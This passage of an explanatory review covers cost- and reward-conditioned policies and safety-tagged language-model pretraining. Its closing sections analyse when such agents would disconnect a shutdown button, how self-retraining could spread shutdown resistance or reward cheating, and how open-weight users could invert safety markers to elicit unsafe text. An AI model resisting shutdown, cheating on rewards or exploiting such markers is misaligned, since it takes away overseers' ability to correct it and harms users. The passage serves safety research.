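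Adding the token is not enough. As Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, training teaches the model to match both the requested reward and the requested cost, but the operator wants as much reward as possible and treats the cost only as an upper limit. The two targets can also conflict. If a user asks for 80 points at a cost of 10, and no recorded episode earned that much within that cost, the model has to miss one of the targets, and ordinary training doesn't teach it which one to miss.

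CDT adds relabelled examples to give the cost limit priority over the return. Suppose the best recorded episode within a cost of 10 earned 60 points at a cost of 8. The program copies the episode and raises every return-to-go by 20 and every cost-to-go by 2, labelling the copy as the response to a request for 80 points at a cost of 10. The model learns to answer an impossible request with the best behaviour that stays within the limit.

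Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five simulated tasks in which cars, drones and four-legged robots had to stay inside boundaries or below a speed limit. They scaled the costs so that the maximum allowed is 1.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
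| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Behaviour cloning, safe episodes only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |

Relabelling brought every task within the limit and reduced the reward by only two points. The actual cost rose and fell with the requested cost and stayed below it, but levelled off once the requested cost exceeded the highest cost in the data.

Liu and colleagues used data that suited the method unusually well. They collected it with a safe-learning algorithm whose cost limit they gradually raised, then removed some of the episodes with the most common combinations of reward and cost. They also filtered out episodes with an implausibly high reward and low cost, because relabelling could otherwise use a lucky episode as the example for many requests.

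Bai and colleagues' bound on the gap between request and result grows with ε(1/α + 2)H², the same expression that Brandfonbrener and colleagues derived for returns. Here, α is the probability that the recorded agents achieved the requested reward and the requested cost in the same episode, so the bound is looser when the data contain few such episodes. If each occurs in 10% of episodes and they are independent, both occur together in only 1%, and the factor 1/α + 2 rises from 12 to 102. When fast runs usually break the limit, fast runs that stay within it, which an operator most wants, are even rarer.

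RCDT changes how the policy is trained. It penalises estimated cost, adjusts the penalty's strength automatically, gives more weight to episodes that combine high reward with low cost, and uses a learned Q-function to favour high returns. The RCDT paper reports better trade-offs between reward and cost than earlier methods, with one policy serving several cost limits. An operator still has to find out what a particular setting does on a particular robot.

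### Adjusting the request cautiously

In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) found that trained CDT policies could exceed the requested cost, fall far short of it, or do both at different settings. Some settings may be unsafe to try, so their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), is designed to stay within the limit while it searches for the best pair of targets, z = (target reward, target cost). The policy's weights stay frozen throughout.

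The search uses *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that predict the result at an untried setting from results at similar settings and estimate how uncertain the prediction is.

1. The operator supplies at least one pair of targets known to keep the average cost within the limit.
2. The program runs the agent with a safe pair, for 20 episodes in the experiments, and records the average reward and cost.
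3. One Gaussian process updates its predictions of the reward for every candidate pair, and another updates its predictions of the cost.
4. The program adds a candidate to the safe set if a pessimistic estimate keeps its cost within the limit.
5. Among safe pairs that might reveal more safe pairs, the program tries the one whose cost is most uncertain.
6. When little uncertainty remains, the program starts choosing safe pairs that might give the highest reward.

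The pessimistic estimate is the predicted cost plus c standard deviations, where

c = √(2 log(N j² π² / 6Δ))

Here N is the number of candidates, j counts the trials, Δ is the permitted probability of failure, and π is the constant 3.14, not a policy. With 100 candidates and Δ = 0.05, c is about 4.0 on the first trial and 5.0 on the tenth. Suppose the limit is 20 and the predicted cost is 12. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the pessimistic estimate on the first trial is 18, which is within the limit. With a standard deviation of 2.5 it is 22, so the program can't try this setting until it has more evidence from nearby ones.

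Under several assumptions, Wachi and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − Δ, every pair the program tries has an expected cost within the limit.

- *The environment is nearly deterministic, and the data cover the request.* These resemble the conditions for return-conditioned policies, extended to rewards and costs that vary continuously.
- *The network can represent the right policy, and training behaves regularly.* The difference between request and result is then roughly (H²/√n) × F(z) plus a small bias, where n is the number of recorded episodes and F is a smooth random function. Because F is smooth, similar requests have similar errors, which justifies the use of Gaussian processes.
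- *The operator knows a safe starting pair.* Wachi and colleagues consider this mild because a user can simply request a low reward and a low cost. But a policy that does not reliably deliver the cost it is asked for might also miss a low target, so the operator needs some evidence that the starting pair is safe.
- *The cost changes gradually.* A constant, L, limits how much the cost can change between neighbouring settings, and the safety rule adds L times the distance between two pairs as a margin.

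L was zero in the experiments. Under the rule as written, every candidate would then count as safe as soon as one did. The program presumably used each candidate's own pessimistic estimate instead. This is sensible if the Gaussian process is accurate, but it differs from the rule in the proof.

The guarantee also covers only the average cost. If 95 of 100 episodes have a cost of 10 and the other five have a cost of 200, the average is 19.5, which is within a limit of 20. An operator who cannot accept even one episode with a cost of 200 needs a different kind of limit.

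Wachi and colleagues compared PLS with CDT on nine simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. For CDT, they followed the usual rule of requesting the highest reward in the data and setting the target cost equal to the limit. The table shows five of the tasks. Costs above 1 exceed the limit.

| Task | Reward, usual rule | Cost, usual rule | Reward, PLS | Cost, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
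| Drone-Circle | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Ant-Run | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

PLS kept the average cost within the limit on all nine tasks, while the usual rule exceeded it on the two Circle tasks in the table. PLS also earned more reward on five of the nine, partly by letting the cost rise closer to the limit where the usual rule had kept it lower than necessary.

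The two methods used the same network and training settings and differed only in how they chose targets, so the comparison is good evidence that a learned prompt can beat one set by a simple rule. However, as in other comparisons of this kind, the search used trial runs and the rule did not. An operator who tested a few lower targets for cost by hand might also have solved Ant-Circle. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian process may be inaccurate in practice, so a few unsafe trials may occur. They also note that finding near-optimal targets for a policy does not make the policy itself near-optimal.

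### Marking text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the same labelling recipe to language models in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate all of its data, including insults and private details. The researchers scored each sentence automatically, placed a "good" marker before those that passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, and trained a model with 124 million weights on the marked text. The marker is a value prompt with two settings, and the user prompts the model with the good one to generate text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, adds that for toxicity and private information, the program sets the probability of both markers to zero during generation, so the model cannot produce a bad marker partway through the text.

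Average toxicity, measured as a probability between 0 and 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. Discarding the bad text before training was the next best method overall, but it weakened the model's general abilities more on two of the three tasks. Using markers from the start worked better than adding them later. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 when markers were used throughout training and 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half.

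The model remained vulnerable to deliberate attacks despite the markers. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would provoke bad text. The target model's scores for bad text kept rising over ten rounds, although its scores for toxicity and private information stayed well below an ordinary model's.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a related idea in a model with 1.7 billion weights. They inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text. To detect and avoid unsafe output while the model writes, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half after which the tag is most likely to come next.

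They also rewrote harmful web pages as explanations, refusals and moral lessons. In their main test, they trained the model further on school mathematics, which often weakens safety training even though the material is harmless, and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten, refusal and moral-education data | 20.0% |
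| Full method, including tags | 8.4% |

A model that used tags only during later instruction training had a rate of about 30%. Maini and colleagues attribute the difference to when the tags were introduced. But that model began with standard pretraining, so it probably also lacked the rewritten data, which would account for part of the difference.

The second row of the table suggests that removing all unsafe text can backfire, possibly because the model never learns how to respond to it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses similar tags, varies when they first appear, and also aims for a model that knows about harmful topics but avoids unsafe responses. Such a model unavoidably keeps the knowledge it needs to produce the unwanted text.

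### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

A model trained with markers learns two distributions, P(text | good) and P(text | bad), and is trained to model both accurately. If 1% of sentences are bad, an ordinary model produces a bad sentence about 1% of the time, but a perfectly trained model with markers would produce one every time it was given the bad marker. The main experiments of Korbak and colleagues generated text under the good marker, so they do not show how often a real model produces bad text under the bad one. Control policies can perform badly when prompted to, as the lunar lander and Connect Four agents described earlier did.

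Markers therefore give more control to whoever can set them, whatever that person wants. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block the bad marker. If it publishes the weights, anyone can insert the marker, and a user of the tagged model could reverse the search so that it keeps the continuations most likely to precede a warning. Similarly, whoever sets CDT's cost budget can loosen it as easily as tighten it, without retraining the model.

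Control over the marker also helps little if the labels are wrong. Korbak and colleagues used the same automatic scorers to label the training text and judge the results, so an improvement in the score could partly reflect the scorers' mistakes. Their detector for private information counted names of people, places and organisations, so an ordinary sentence about a famous city could count as a leak. In the robot tasks of Liu and colleagues, the cost function covers only boundary crossings and speeding, so a policy could stay within its limit and still do other kinds of damage.

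### Would such an agent resist being switched off?

An agent is *corrigible* if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. A conventional agent trained to maximise its score has a reason to resist, since it earns nothing more once it is shut down. Some writers on AI safety argue that policies that predict behaviour under a requested score differ in this respect. Their example is a game in which an operator occasionally presses a shutdown button and the agent can disconnect the button first.

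1. The policy predicts what recorded agents did when they achieved the requested score. It does not search for the action that gives the highest score.
2. The probability of an action therefore depends on how common it was in the records, as well as on how much it helped.
3. In the records, operators seldom pressed the button and agents seldom disconnected it, including agents that did well.
4. A policy asked for a good score will therefore usually leave the button alone, even though disconnecting it would improve its chances.

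Suppose recorded agents disconnected the button in 1% of episodes, and operators pressed a working button in 10%. An agent that keeps running gets a high score half the time. The chance of a high score is then 0.5 after disconnecting and 0.45 otherwise, so a request for a high score gives

P(disconnect | high score) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.45) ≈ 1.1%

An agent that maximised its chance of a high score would disconnect the button every time.

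Critics object that a user could request a score that is almost impossible to reach without disabling the button. Suppose the operator has a 10% chance of pressing a working button at each step, and the requested score takes 100 steps. An agent that leaves the button alone has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of surviving that long, or about 0.003%. The same calculation now gives a 99.7% probability of disabling the button, although only 1% of the recorded agents did so.

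Defenders reply that a model may encode that an action leads to a high score and still not choose it, because the action is rare in the records. This is correct for the first request but not for the second, because the choice also depends on how likely the requested score is after each action. Here, disconnecting the button becomes the more likely choice once the requested score is 99 times as likely after disconnecting it as after leaving it alone. If no recorded agent ever disconnected the button, the formula gives the action a probability of zero. The result of requesting a score beyond every recorded one depends on how the network generalises, which neither side claims to know.

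By this argument, such a policy is unlikely to resist shutdown if the recorded agents rarely resisted it and the user requests scores that those agents often reached without resisting. The first condition can easily fail. Many datasets for return-conditioned policies come from conventional agents that were learning to maximise reward, and if those agents had learned to disconnect the button, the policy would imitate them.

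Small probabilities can also add up. An agent with a 1% chance of disconnecting the button at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. Sampling at a lower *temperature*, which favours the most likely actions, reduces this risk. Halving the temperature squares the odds at each step and lowers the 100-step risk to about 1%. But if a request makes disconnecting the most likely action, a lower temperature makes it even more likely.

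### Retraining on the agent's own successes

Imitation also limits what an agent can achieve, so developers often continue training on the agent's own attempts, as Amin and colleagues did with π∗0.6. This weakens the argument about shutdown, because the records no longer come only from the original agents.

In the first shutdown example, requesting a high score multiplies the odds that the agent disconnects the button by 0.5/0.45, or about 1.11. If developers train each new version only on the previous version's attempts and always request a high score, the odds grow by that factor every round. After 44 rounds, the agent disconnects the button more often than not, even though nobody has raised the requested score or directly rewarded resisting shutdown.

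Writers on this risk disagree about how quickly an unwanted strategy would spread. Suppose an agent has 10,000 recorded attempts, and in one of them it discovers by chance a way of cheating that earns far more than any other. If the program requests a return typical of the best 5%, only one of the 500 relevant attempts involves cheating, so an accurate model would cheat about 0.2% of the time, and people might notice the first few cases and penalise them. But if the program always requests the highest return so far, the model has only the cheating attempt to imitate, and the agent could switch to cheating immediately. Sceptics add that a real network does not keep exact counts and might change its behaviour sharply after one striking success, even with the more modest request.

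A proposed safeguard keeps a fixed share of the original human records in the training data. In the shutdown example, if half of the data always came from those records, the probability of disconnecting would settle at about 1.2% instead of continuing to grow. But the protection depends on the requested score. If disconnecting tripled the chance of reaching that score, the same mixture would let the probability of disconnecting rise to about 52%.
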